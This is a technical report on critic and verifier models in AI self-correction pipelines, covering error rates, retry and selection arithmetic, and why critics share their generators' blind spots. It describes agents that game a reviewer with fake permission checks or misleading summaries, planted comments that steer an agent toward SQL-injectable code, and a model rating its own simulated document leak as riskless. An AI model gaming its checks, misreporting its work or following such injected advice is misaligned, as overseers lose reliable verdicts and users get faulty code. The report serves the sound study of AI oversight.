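# Single critic models as hidden points of failure in AI self-correction pipelines

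## What a critic model does in a self-correction pipeline

A self-correction pipeline is a chain of AI steps in which one model, the generator, produces a piece of work and another, the critic, judges it before it goes further. The two may be the same model working from different prompts. Papers also call the critic a verifier, judge, reviewer, evaluator or reward model, mostly depending on their subfield. The critic may return a yes or no, a number, or a written list of faults. The gate is the point where the critic's verdict decides whether the work goes forward.

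For example, a coding agent might receive a bug report and write a patch, which a critic model then reviews. If the critic approves the patch, the pipeline merges it into the product. Otherwise, the agent gets the critic's comments and tries again.

Something close to this already runs in practice. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an OpenAI team whose Codex agents wrote every line of an internal product, about a million lines in five months. The agents review their own changes, request reviews from other agents, and keep revising until all the agent reviewers are satisfied. Humans may review a change but don't have to, and the agents often merge their own work. (That team also runs automated tests and has the agents operate the finished app, so its reviewers do not work alone. In the simple example above, the reviewer does.)

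Some early work on model-written critiques aimed to help human evaluators. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to point out flaws in summaries, and human labelers who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws. The larger models could also use their own critiques to improve their summaries. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) removed the human from the process and had a single model draft, criticize and rewrite its output until a stopping condition was met. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) split the work among an actor, an evaluator and a third model that turned failures into written lessons, and repeated the loop until the evaluator judged the attempt correct. In several of its experiments the evaluator was an exact-match grader or a hand-written rule, so those results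 give little evidence of how well a model would do as the evaluator.

### Five uses of a verdict

In revision, the critic comments on a draft and the generator rewrites it in response, sometimes using a written list of principles, as in constitutional AI. *LEDGE* (2026) studies a loop for generated images in which the critic chooses to keep an image, edit it or flag it for review. If the critic chooses to edit, it writes an instruction for a separate editor model to carry out. The study counts repairs, where a wrong image becomes right, separately from regressions, where a right image becomes wrong. A critic can cause a regression by requesting an unnecessary edit, and the editor can carry out a good instruction badly.

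Some pipelines add a second verdict after the rewrite, on whether the new version is better than the old one. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) checked these decisions on writing tasks, using a different critic from outside the loop. With the smaller of two models, the outside critic preferred the revision to the draft in about 71% of the cases the loop had accepted and 51% of those it had rejected. The loop did much better than chance, but it also accepted 33 revisions that lowered the outside score and rejected 132 that would have raised it. These counts depend on the judgment of the outside critic, which is also a model.

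In the coding example, the agent retries until the reviewer approves its patch. Aksu (2026) gives this kind of loop as a short algorithm in *Maestro Order*. It samples a candidate, returns it if every verifier accepts, otherwise samples again, and gives up after a fixed number of rejections. Han (2026) observes in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that whatever such a loop returns has, by construction, passed its checks. If the reviewer rejects a correct patch, the agent has to spend time producing another, but if it approves a wrong one, that patch is released.

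A critic can also choose among several candidates. For example, the agent writes eight patches and the reviewer picks the one it scores highest. The critic only needs to rank the candidates well, so a reviewer that scores every patch far too generously may still pick the best one. But if the reviewer overrates a particular kind of bad patch, picking the highest score favors patches of that kind.

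The remaining two uses change the generator itself. In reinforcement learning the critic supplies the reward. The model in training writes several responses to a prompt, the critic scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Over many rounds the model moves toward whatever the critic scores highly. Where no program can check the answer, the critic is usually a reward model, a network that developers have trained (typically on people's choices between pairs of responses) to predict which response a person would prefer. Developers also subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model. In the form that *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives:

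total reward = critic's score − λ · D_KL(current model ‖ starting model)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's distribution of responses has moved from the starting one, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty can be very light. That project set λ at 0.001, and its researchers thought the penalty probably made little difference during most of training. Many newer systems use the GRPO algorithm, which scores each response relative to the average of its group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the critic accepts, including mistakes.

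A critic can also act less directly, by filtering training data. It decides which outputs to keep, and the generator then trains to imitate them. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) analyzes a system that delivers a small model's answer to the user if the critic accepts it and, in one variant, uses the same verdict to add the answer to the small model's next training set. If the critic rejects the answer, a stronger model writes a replacement. *VerifierBench* (2026) deals with agents that write their own checking programs for this purpose. A faulty checker can repeatedly reward the same violation or reject valid solutions.

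A team can use one critic for all five jobs. The critic's comments guide the revision, its approval ends the retries, and its scores determine which patch is selected. The team can later use the same scores and approvals to train the next version of the agent.

### Two error rates and a base rate

Four quantities describe a critic that says yes or no.

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the generator's outputs that are correct before any checking.
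- The true acceptance rate, *t*, is the share of correct outputs that the critic approves.
- The false acceptance rate, *f*, is the share of wrong outputs that the critic approves.
- The acceptance rate, *a*, is the share of all outputs that the critic approves.

Approvals come either from correct outputs or from wrong ones, so

*a* = *p*·*t* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

Suppose the agent writes 100 patches and 70 are correct. A reviewer with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2 approves 63 of the correct patches and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, so *a* = 0.69. *a* can be calculated from the pipeline's logs alone, but measuring the other three numbers requires checking which patches were actually correct. Those three numbers are also specific to the combination of critic, generator and kind of task, and a reviewer that is good at catching one agent's mistakes may be poor at catching another's.

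A team also needs to decide what counts as "correct". According to OpenAI's documentation page *Codex code review in GitHub*, the reviewer flags only the two most serious classes of issue, so a patch with only lesser faults gets no comment. A team that treats the absence of comments as approval is therefore using a looser standard than it may realize, and *f* will be higher if the team later counts every bug.

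The papers do not agree on names for the two errors. Gupta and Joshi call a wrong answer that earns reward a false positive, and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) likewise uses the term for buggy code that a model accepts. *CREDENCE* (2026), on a pipeline that breaks claims into parts, calls an accepted flawed output a false negative. Both usages are reasonable, since "positive" can mean "this is correct" or "there is a fault here". The symbols also conflict. Han writes β for the true acceptance rate, while *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* uses β for *f*, the share of errors that get through. The rest of this report instead uses "false acceptance" for approving a wrong output and "false rejection" for refusing a correct one.

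### The removal test

A critic is a single point of failure when nothing later in the pipeline would correct its verdict. One way to test for this is to replace the critic with a coin flip, or with a stub that approves everything, and see what changes downstream.

Both substitutes accept correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, with *t* = *f* = 0.5 for the coin and *t* = *f* = 1 for the stub. In a retry loop with fresh, independent attempts, a share *p* of the accepted answers is correct with either one, but the coin needs two attempts on average and the stub needs one. When choosing among candidates, the coin picks at random. As a filter, the stub keeps all the data and the coin keeps a random half.

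Suppose an agent writes 1,000 patches and 200 are wrong. If a stub that approves every patch replaces the reviewer, all 200 pass the gate. If a later test suite stops 190 of them, the reviewer was mostly catching errors that the test suite would have caught anyway. If all 200 reach users, the pipeline depended on the reviewer to catch them.

If a reviewer already approves 98% of patches, right or wrong, replacing it with the stub will also change almost nothing, because the reviewer was rejecting so few. A small change therefore doesn't show that the reviewer is unimportant. The test should measure both the difference the swap makes and the number of wrong patches that reach users with the reviewer and with the stub.

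Madaan and colleagues ran an early test of how much the critic's feedback matters. On a code-speedup task, their model scored 27.5 with specific feedback, 26.0 with generic feedback, and 24.8 with none. On rewriting reviews to reverse their sentiment, the same three conditions gave 43.2, 31.2, and 0, so feedback mattered far more there than in the code task. In math, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, much like a stub that approves every answer, and accuracy barely changed.

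*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) compared a trained critic's selection with a naive choice among candidates that had passed a basic filter. The naive choice solved 67 of 200 problems and the critic's choice solved 85, while a perfect selector could have solved 88. Removing the critic therefore loses most of the gain from having several candidates. Pipelines with two verdicts need a separate test without each one. In *ESC* (2026), where image-reading models correct themselves, one variant removes the first verdict by sending every first answer to revision, and another removes the second by always returning the revised answer.

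Whether a critic helps can change when the generator does. In a March 2026 post on agents that build whole applications, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic describes removing components of such a system one at a time to learn which ones improved the result. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the generator, the evaluator caught meaningful problems throughout the build. With Opus 4.6, many tasks came out fine without the evaluator, and it helped only on the parts that were still hard for the model. In the terms above, *p* had risen, so the critic had fewer errors to catch. These are one engineer's judgments from reading logs and trying the apps, without error rates, but they fit the arithmetic.

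Later checks can reduce or remove a pipeline's dependence on its critic. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), a verification agent sends a mathematical proof back for revision until it passes, and then a second system translates the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If the verification agent approves a bad proof, the translation should fail, provided that the formal statement matches the intended one. In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), a critic judges ideas for machine-learning experiments, and the system runs a real test on the ideas where repeated critic runs disagree. Testing about 30% of the ideas this way catches about 70% of the critic's errors. It misses the other 30%, which the critic makes with confidence, so the system still depends on the critic's judgment in those cases.

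The critic's contribution is harder to judge in training, because a model can improve even when coin flips decide its rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that if the starting model can already produce useful behavior for the task, some of the random updates will happen to reinforce it. But when *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained a Qwen math model on newly generated calculation problems, which it could not have seen before, only correct rewards brought steady improvement, while random ones brought small, unstable gains at best. An improvement over the untrained model is therefore weak evidence that the critic contributed anything. The fair comparison is with a second training run on coin-flip rewards.

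### Why the dependence stays hidden

Most broken software components crash or produce error messages, but a critic that has stopped catching errors produces approvals, which look the same as approvals of correct work. The problem is worse when the same verdict also serves as the quality metric, the training label and the release criterion, as it often does. Suppose the reviewing model never flags missing permission checks. The dashboard counts approved patches as good, the next agent trains on them, and the release goes out when every patch is approved. All three rely on the same verdict, so there is no discrepancy between them for anyone to investigate.

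*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a math model that relies on one critic, the verifier, for many jobs. The verifier's score is the reward for the model that writes proofs. The verifier also labels new proofs for its own next round of training by analyzing them repeatedly, and further model judgments check those analyses. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labeling entirely. In the hardest searches, a single model both writes and verifies proofs. It selects the 64 best-scoring proofs for further work and stops when one passes all 64 checks. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems also relies on the final verifier's votes. If the verifier tended to accept a particular bad argument, all these steps would have favored proofs that contained it.

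Shao and colleagues did use a check from outside the loop, in which mathematicians graded the competition proofs and credited the system with five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That grading is much stronger evidence than the in-house chart, because the mathematicians could have disagreed with the verifier.

Many pipelines have no such graders. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* explains that ground truth exists in the analysis but is not available to the loop, because anyone who had it would verify with it directly.

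Several measurements can all miss the same problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model validate nearly anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* of a course on post-training that the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics, although one of its several reward signals overpowered the rest. Offline benchmarks looked good and users in A/B tests preferred the new version. Expert testers said the model "felt off", but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

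## How one critic's errors pass through retries, selection and revision

### Retrying until the critic accepts

The simplest pipeline to analyze is one where no model is learning and an agent keeps writing patches until a reviewer approves one. On each attempt, the agent writes a correct patch that the reviewer approves with probability *p*·*t*, and a wrong patch that the reviewer approves with probability (1 − *p*)·*f*. Rejected patches never leave the loop, so the chance *q* that the delivered patch is wrong depends only on the balance between those two numbers:

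*q* = (1 − *p*)·*f* / (*p*·*t* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)

If a reviewer has *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, and 60% of the agent's attempts are correct, then out of 100 attempts the reviewer approves 54 correct patches and 12 wrong ones, so *q* is 12/66, or 18%. On harder bugs, where only 10% of attempts are correct, it approves 9 correct patches and 27 wrong ones, so *q* is 27/36, or 75%. The reviewer has the same error rates in both cases, but *q* is higher on the harder bugs because many more of the attempts are wrong.

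The reviewer still helps with the hard bugs, since without it 90% of the patches would be wrong. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) expresses the same formula in terms of odds. Approval multiplies the odds that an output is correct by *t*/*f*. Here that ratio is 3, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3. If *t* and *f* are equal, the ratio is 1 and approval carries no information.

These error rates are realistic for a model acting as critic. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement on a set of math problems in which a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. They also cite a test in which a reward model had the opposite tendency, accepting only 2% of wrong answers but rejecting 39% of correct ones.

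Most real loops give up after some number of attempts. For the hard bugs above, the outcomes per 100 bugs would be:

| Attempts allowed | Correct patch delivered | Wrong patch delivered | Nothing delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 27 | 64 |
| 2 | 15 | 44 | 41 |
| 5 | 22 | 67 | 11 |
| 10 | 25 | 74 | 1 |

Three of every four delivered patches are wrong in every row. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that, for any check that works the same way on every attempt, the cap on retries changes how often the loop returns something but not the error rate among the results it returns. Whether more attempts are worthwhile therefore depends on how much harm a wrong patch does. In this example, the loop does more harm than good at any cap if the harm from a wrong patch is more than a third of the benefit from a correct one.

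False rejections are harmless in this arithmetic only if the critic would accept some correct answer when the agent retries. *VerifierBench* found that 88–96% of the false rejections by model-written checking programs came from programs that rejected every test case for their task, right or wrong, so retrying can't help on those tasks.

Errors also build up over tasks with several steps. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives that if each of *n* steps has its own retry loop and nothing later repairs a bad step, the whole task fails with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, where *q* is the chance that a step ends wrong. With *q* at 18%, a five-step task fails 63% of the time. The formula assumes that every step has the same *q*, but in experiments with GPT-6 Astra, Zhao and colleagues found that error rates varied sharply from step to step, so using an average can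 mislead.

### Adding a second check

Suppose the team adds another reviewer with the same error rates and requires both to approve. If the two err independently, a wrong patch passes both with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and a correct one with probability 0.81. For the hard bugs, *q* falls from 75% to 50%, and for the easier ones from 18% to 7%. However, the agent now needs about six attempts per hard bug, up from about three.

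If the second reviewer gives the same verdict as the first on every patch, *q* stays at 75% and the team has paid for a second review that changed nothing. A second reviewer can even make *q* worse. If it approves all the wrong patches that the first one approved, but independently rejects a tenth of the correct ones, *q* rises to 77%.

Real pairs of critics fall somewhere between these extremes, because critics often share blind spots with each other and with the generator. Han calculates the effect of partial sharing for an example in which half the answers are correct to begin with, each check catches 70% of errors and never rejects a correct answer, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the checks were independent, five of them would leave 0.2% of the accepted answers wrong. With the correlation, 4.7% are wrong, about twenty times as many. The errors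 that survive the first check are mostly ones that this kind of critic tends to miss, so the errors left for each later check are harder to catch.

Han also shows that errors the critics never catch set a lower limit on *q*. Suppose one in ten wrong patches for the hard bugs has an error that no reviewer in the family notices. Even with unlimited checks and no false rejections, 47% of the approved patches would be wrong.

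### Why extra attempts favor wrong answers

Real workloads mix easy and hard tasks, and on such a mix more retries raise the error rate. Suppose half of the bugs are easy (*p* = 0.6) and half are hard (*p* = 0.1). Among patches approved on the first attempt, 38% are wrong. If the agent keeps going until every bug has an approved patch, 47% are wrong, because the agent finishes most of the easy bugs early and later approvals come increasingly from the hard ones.

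Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on short programming problems. Their critics were the ordinary unit tests that come with each problem, and a much larger set of hidden tests showed which accepted programs were correct. One task asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution converted decimals to integers but passed because the ordinary tests contained only integers.

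Weaker models produced more of these false passes, which limits how much retrying can help. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's *accepted* attempts, no number of retries lets the weak model catch up. Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to each false pass. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even with free computation. At high enough penalties, it was zero. The models are old now and the rise was much steeper for some than for others, so the exact numbers won't carry over, but the limit on retrying will because it follows from the formula for *q* whenever *f* is above zero.

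### What one verifier did in a customer-service test

A flawed critic can still be well worth using. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) ran agents on simulated retail customer service tasks such as returns, exchanges and order changes. A hidden check determined whether each episode ended correctly. In one configuration, a verifier read the end of the conversation and accepted or rejected the result.

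Of 229 episodes in that configuration, 92 were correct and 137 were wrong. The verifier rejected 83 of the wrong ones and 16 of the correct ones. Without its rejections, 57% of all episodes would have been false passes, meaning wrong results that the system treated as finished. With them, the figure was 21%. (A separate set of runs without a verifier had a false-pass rate of 58%, so the comparison holds up either way.)

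The verifier did this with very little information. It was the same model as the agent, received at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and had no access to the store's database. It added less than a cent per episode. A much larger setup that combined planning, memory, repair and verification avoided only slightly more false passes, 49.8 percentage points against 48.4, at about twelve times the added cost.

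Replacing this one verifier with a stub that accepts everything would raise the number of false passes from 48 to 131. Even with the verifier working, at least 39% of the results it accepted were wrong, because so many of the agents' results were wrong to begin with. The verifier ran after the agent had finished acting, so rejecting an episode did not reverse a mistaken refund. In a small pilot on airline bookings, the verifier again rejected 61% of the wrong results, but also 7 of the 17 correct ones.

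### Choosing the best of several candidates

When a pipeline picks the highest-scoring of *N* candidates, the critic's accept and reject rates matter less than how well its scores track true quality. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analyze a simple model in which scores and true quality both follow bell curves, measured in standard deviations from the average, with correlation ρ between them. They prove that

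expected true quality of the pick = ρ × expected highest score among *N* candidates

With a perfect critic, ρ is 1 and the pipeline gets the full benefit of having *N* candidates; with ρ = 0.5 it gets half. The proof splits each candidate's true quality into ρ times its score, which is the part the score predicts, and a remainder. The remainder is unrelated to the scores, so it averages zero even for the top-scoring candidate.

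The highest score among eight patches is expected to be about 1.42 standard deviations above average. A reviewer with ρ = 0.5 therefore picks a patch whose true quality is, on average, 0.71 standard deviations above the mean, roughly what a perfect reviewer would get from two or three patches. The expected maximum grows very gradually as candidates are added, so this reviewer needs about 30 patches to match a perfect reviewer choosing among 4.

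The winning score also overstates the winner's quality. In the example, the reviewer gives its pick a score of 1.42, but the pick's true quality is 0.71. This gap widens as the number of candidates grows. A dashboard that tracks winning scores would show steady improvement, but about half of that improvement would not be real.

Reddy and Karmakar found in their experiments that correlation is a poor predictor of selection results outside this idealized model. In an artificial programming task, a critic with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 32% of a perfect critic's result with 4,096 candidates. Real language-model judges achieved 74% with 32 candidates, far better than their correlation of about 0.12 would suggest, because they were good at picking out the top few. The result depends on how well the critic ranks the top candidates, and correlation can overstate or understate this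 because it averages over all candidates.

A larger *N* can make the critic's picks worse, although the model predicts that it always helps a little. In a smaller version of the programming task, the quality of the picks peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell, while the critic's scores kept rising. With enough candidates, some bad programs will happen to have surface features that the critic scores highly. Training against a fixed critic can produce the same pattern. Scores can become inflated even if no candidate is an attempt to deceive the critic. When Reddy and Karmakar asked a model to write answers that would inflate a judge's score, it failed, but selecting among ordinary answers was enough to produce a gap of 0.53 between the judge's score and the result of running the code.

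### When adding a critic lowers performance

The critics discussed so far choose among outputs. A critic that interrupts the generator or tells it what to change can turn a success into a failure, and the pipeline may then do worse than it would with no critic.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small critic to predict, during an agent's run, whether the run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning that it would give a randomly chosen failing run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning message.

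On questions that require combining facts from several documents, undoing actions cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38%. A second agent lost a few points and a third was about level in its best setting. The effect depends on two rates. Let *r* be the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successful runs that it ruins. Then

change in success rate = (1 − *p*)·*r* − *p*·*d*

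On a set of simulated household tasks, a pilot with one agent gave *r* ≈ 0.12 and *d* ≈ 0.56. The agent failed 89% of the time on its own, so it had few successes to lose, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. In the full test, the better of the two warning settings produced a gain of 2.8 points. By the same formula, an agent with the same *r* and *d* that succeeded half the time would lose 22 points.

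Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent had been about to answer correctly. A single undo could make it drop the right answer and start an unnecessary search, which triggered further interventions. One agent succeeded in 57% of runs without interruptions, 51% when the critic decided when to interrupt, and 49% when interruptions were equally frequent but random. So most of the loss came from the interruptions themselves. A perfect predictor that intervened only in runs that were going to fail would have gained 4 to 8 points, while perfectly choosing the better of two finished runs would have gained 7 to 11.

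The AUROC may also overstate how well the critic detects failing runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that when a test pools runs from many tasks, a critic can score well just by recognizing which tasks are hard. That doesn't help it tell which run of a given task is going wrong, and it needs to know this before interrupting. The 0.94 figure pools runs from 21 test tasks, so it could partly reflect differences in task difficulty.

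Bad advice can do harm even when the final choice is based on a real test. *The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied automated searches for a good machine-learning pipeline. In each of eight rounds, a language model read the results so far and recommended which of 96 configurations to try next, and the search kept the best one it found. The control picked configurations at random. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 2024 as the critic, the search did worse than the control on 7 of 8 datasets. The typical loss was about 0.03 AUROC, and on the worst dataset the result fell from 0.93 to 0.68.

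The critic wasted the search's limited rounds by repeatedly pointing it toward poor options. It could not get a bad configuration accepted, because a measured score decided which one won. When Du and colleagues injected errors, random bad suggestions did almost no harm, but consistently misleading ones did a lot. Newer and stronger critics did much less damage (Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within 0.006 of random search on all six datasets in that comparison), and the harm from the 8-billion-parameter model nearly vanished when the search had more options and more rounds. But even an ideal critic would have beaten random search by less than 0.01, so there was very little to gain.

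Revision is riskier still, because the generator may overwrite work that was already right. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a model follow instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length or format, and then revise its answers. They compared several kinds of feedback, including a request to revise with no comments.

| Feedback | Requirements met after one revision |
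|---|---|
| None, original answer kept | 84% |
| Judge that never saw the instruction | 70% |
| Bare request to revise | 87% |
| Judge that saw the instruction | 88% |
| Exact list of failed requirements | 90% |

With feedback from the judge that wasn't given the instruction, the model fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. With the bare request, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge's comments therefore barely changed how many requirements the model fixed, but led it to break about six times as many. Over half of the broken requirements were ones the judge had wrongly flagged, and the rest were side effects of other edits. On a subset of the answers, three rounds of this feedback lowered the share of requirements met from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

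Hiding the whole instruction from a judge is an extreme test. In a more realistic version, the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, as happens when those sit in a separate system prompt, and scores still fell by 8 points. The critic isn't always the cause, though. On grade-school math problems, simply asking the model to revise, without any comments, did the most damage. Accuracy fell from 88% to 69%, because a model told to revise a correct solution tends to change it. A fair test of a critic therefore needs two controls, one where the model keeps its first answer and one where it revises without comments. The choice of critic also matters. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and the full task in view, revision improved results on all three datasets that Kumar and colleagues tried.

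Earlier experiments had already found that self-criticism can reduce accuracy. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) had a 2023 version of GPT-4 propose solutions to puzzles, check them, and try again for up to 15 rounds. Accuracy fell from 16% to 2% on coloring graphs and from 5% to 3% on Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, though it rose from 40% to 55% on planning how to stack blocks. In the graph task, the model rejected 96% of correct solutions, so it discarded good answers and used up its rounds on worse ones. When an exact checking program replaced GPT-4 as the checker, accuracy rose on every task. GPT-4's scores are weak evidence about current models, but any loop with a limit on attempts can still reject a correct answer and then fail to find another.

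### When the generator adapts to the critic's feedback

The formula for *q* assumes that every attempt starts from scratch. In most agent systems, the generator revises the same draft using the critic's comments, so the critic's error rates change from round to round.

Suppose the reviewer objects that a patch doesn't check the user's permissions. The agent might add a proper check, or it might instead add one that always passes or a code comment claiming that another module handles it. In the last two cases the patch is as wrong as before, but the reviewer's objection no longer appears to apply. This can happen without the agent intending it, because an edit that satisfies the reviewer is often easier to find than one that fixes the problem, and the loop stops at the first edit the reviewer accepts.

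Suppose the reviewer faces 100 wrong patches, each rejection leads to a real repair 20% of the time, and the agent gets five rounds. If *f* stays at 0.3, the reviewer approves 64 of the patches while they are still wrong. If each round of edits makes the remaining faults harder to spot, so that *f* rises by 0.1 each time, it approves 75. Most of the wrong approvals in this example come from giving the reviewer repeated chances to make a mistake, and the adaptation adds to them.

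This also means a critic's error rates on a fixed test set may differ inside the loop. In a separate test by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted 79% of correct Game of 24 solutions and 10% of wrong ones. By Aksu's rule, approval should multiply the odds of a correct answer almost eightfold, yet the self-correction loop did worse than a single attempt.

One way to limit the problem is to discard the critic's comments and have the generator start again. With an exact checker, Stechly and colleagues found that 15 fresh attempts did about as well as 15 rounds of feedback on most of their tasks, so the comments added little. That may not be true for current models on long tasks, where a specific comment can save much of the work of starting over. Another option is to approve an output only once it has passed enough checks to reach a fixed level of evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive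 Proof* (2026) describes an acceptance rule that caps the chance of approving a false claim however the model adapts its answers, provided the reviewer has a reliable upper limit on how often each check passes a false claim. A team that keeps its revision loop can at least measure *f* separately for first drafts and for drafts revised several times.

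## Why a critic misses errors made by the model it checks

A critic's *f* varies from one generator to another, and it also depends on how the pipeline presents the work.

Suppose the coding agent writes a patch that lets any logged-in user delete another user's files, and the reviewer approves it. There are at least four possible reasons. Both models may be working from the false assumption that the web framework checks permissions by default. The reviewer may be the agent itself, answering a follow-up question about work it has just finished, and models tend to be lenient in that position. The agent may have written in its summary that only administrators can reach this page, and the reviewer may have accepted this without checking. Or the reviewer may rate the patch highly because the code reads like its own.

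These causes need different fixes, even though all of them could be called "bias". Moving the review to a new conversation can reduce leniency, but it doesn't correct a false belief that the critic shares with the agent. A critic model from another company may not share that belief, but it could still rely on the agent's misleading summary.

### Shared knowledge gaps

A critic can check an answer by solving the problem independently and comparing the results. It then approves a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake.

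*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on Helm, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on HuggingFace's leaderboard, where questions usually had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

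Suppose an agent gets 30 of 100 Helm questions wrong, and the critic gets 15 of those 30 wrong too. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of those 15, the critic approves 9 of the 30 wrong answers, so *f* is 0.3. If their wrong options matched only as often as expected by chance, the critic would approve 5, and *f* would be 0.17.

Two models can be expected to choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are tempting to almost anyone. A critic that makes the same mistake as the model it checks will still approve it, even if the mistake is a common one. But errors in the answer key would overstate the problem, because two good models may agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong.

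Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. Using a critic from another company therefore removes only some of the shared errors.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company or family as the grader, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones, because their correct answers were marked wrong whenever the key was wrong.

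The agreement rate among wrong answers leaves out how often two models fail on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA that covers both:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option, given the probabilities each assigns to the options, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is what two models with the same accuracies would reach if their errors were unrelated. For questions with *k* options and models that give the right option average probabilities *c*₁ and *c*₂,

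expected agreement = *c*₁·*c*₂ + (1 − *c*₁)·(1 − *c*₂) / (*k* − 1)

If two models are each 80% accurate on four-option questions and their errors are unrelated, they should agree about 65% of the time, because both are right on 64% of questions and both pick the same wrong option on about 1%. CAPA measures agreement beyond that expected level. It is 0 if the models agree 65% of the time and 0.42 if they agree 80% of the time.

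Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, but with accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

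Goel and colleagues call this "affinity bias", but a judge can behave this way without favoring similar models. If it shares their false beliefs, it will mark their wrong answers as correct. The similarity scores fit this explanation because they were based on which options the models chose, not on their writing style. However, the result is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues note that they did not establish the cause.

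They also compared 130 models and found that errors became more alike as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers. Both studies predate the current models, so they don't show how much those models' errors overlap. But they are a reason to measure the overlap between a particular generator and critic, even if both are very capable.

### Leniency toward the critic's own turn

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each labeled as the user's or the model's. A patch that an agent reviews in answer to a follow-up question is in one of the model's turns, while the same patch given to a separate reviewer in a new conversation is in the user's turn.

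In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judge work differently when it is presented as their own. The models judged the same work in a fresh conversation and as their own previous turn. In a third format, they produced the work and rated it in a single reply.

In one test, models wrote patches for real software issues and rated how likely each patch was to be correct, while the projects' test suites showed which ones worked. The chance that a model rated a randomly chosen failing patch above a working one was about 1% in a fresh conversation, 8% when the patch was in the previous turn, and 11% when the rating came in the same reply as the patch (AUROC 0.99, 0.92 and 0.89). Ratings rose most for wrong patches, so at a fixed approval threshold, the share of wrong patches approved would increase more than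 the share of working ones.

In another test, Khullar and colleagues planted code comments disguised as a maintainer's notes to steer the agent toward unsafe choices, such as writing code open to SQL injection. They kept only the patches where the agent had followed the bad advice, then asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was about five times as likely to approve a patch when it appeared in the model's own earlier turn than in a fresh conversation. This ratio doesn't show how many such patches would be approved in practice, since that also depends on the approval rate in a fresh conversation.

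In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Such extreme changes in the other direction, with the model rating its own action as riskier, were five to ten times less common.

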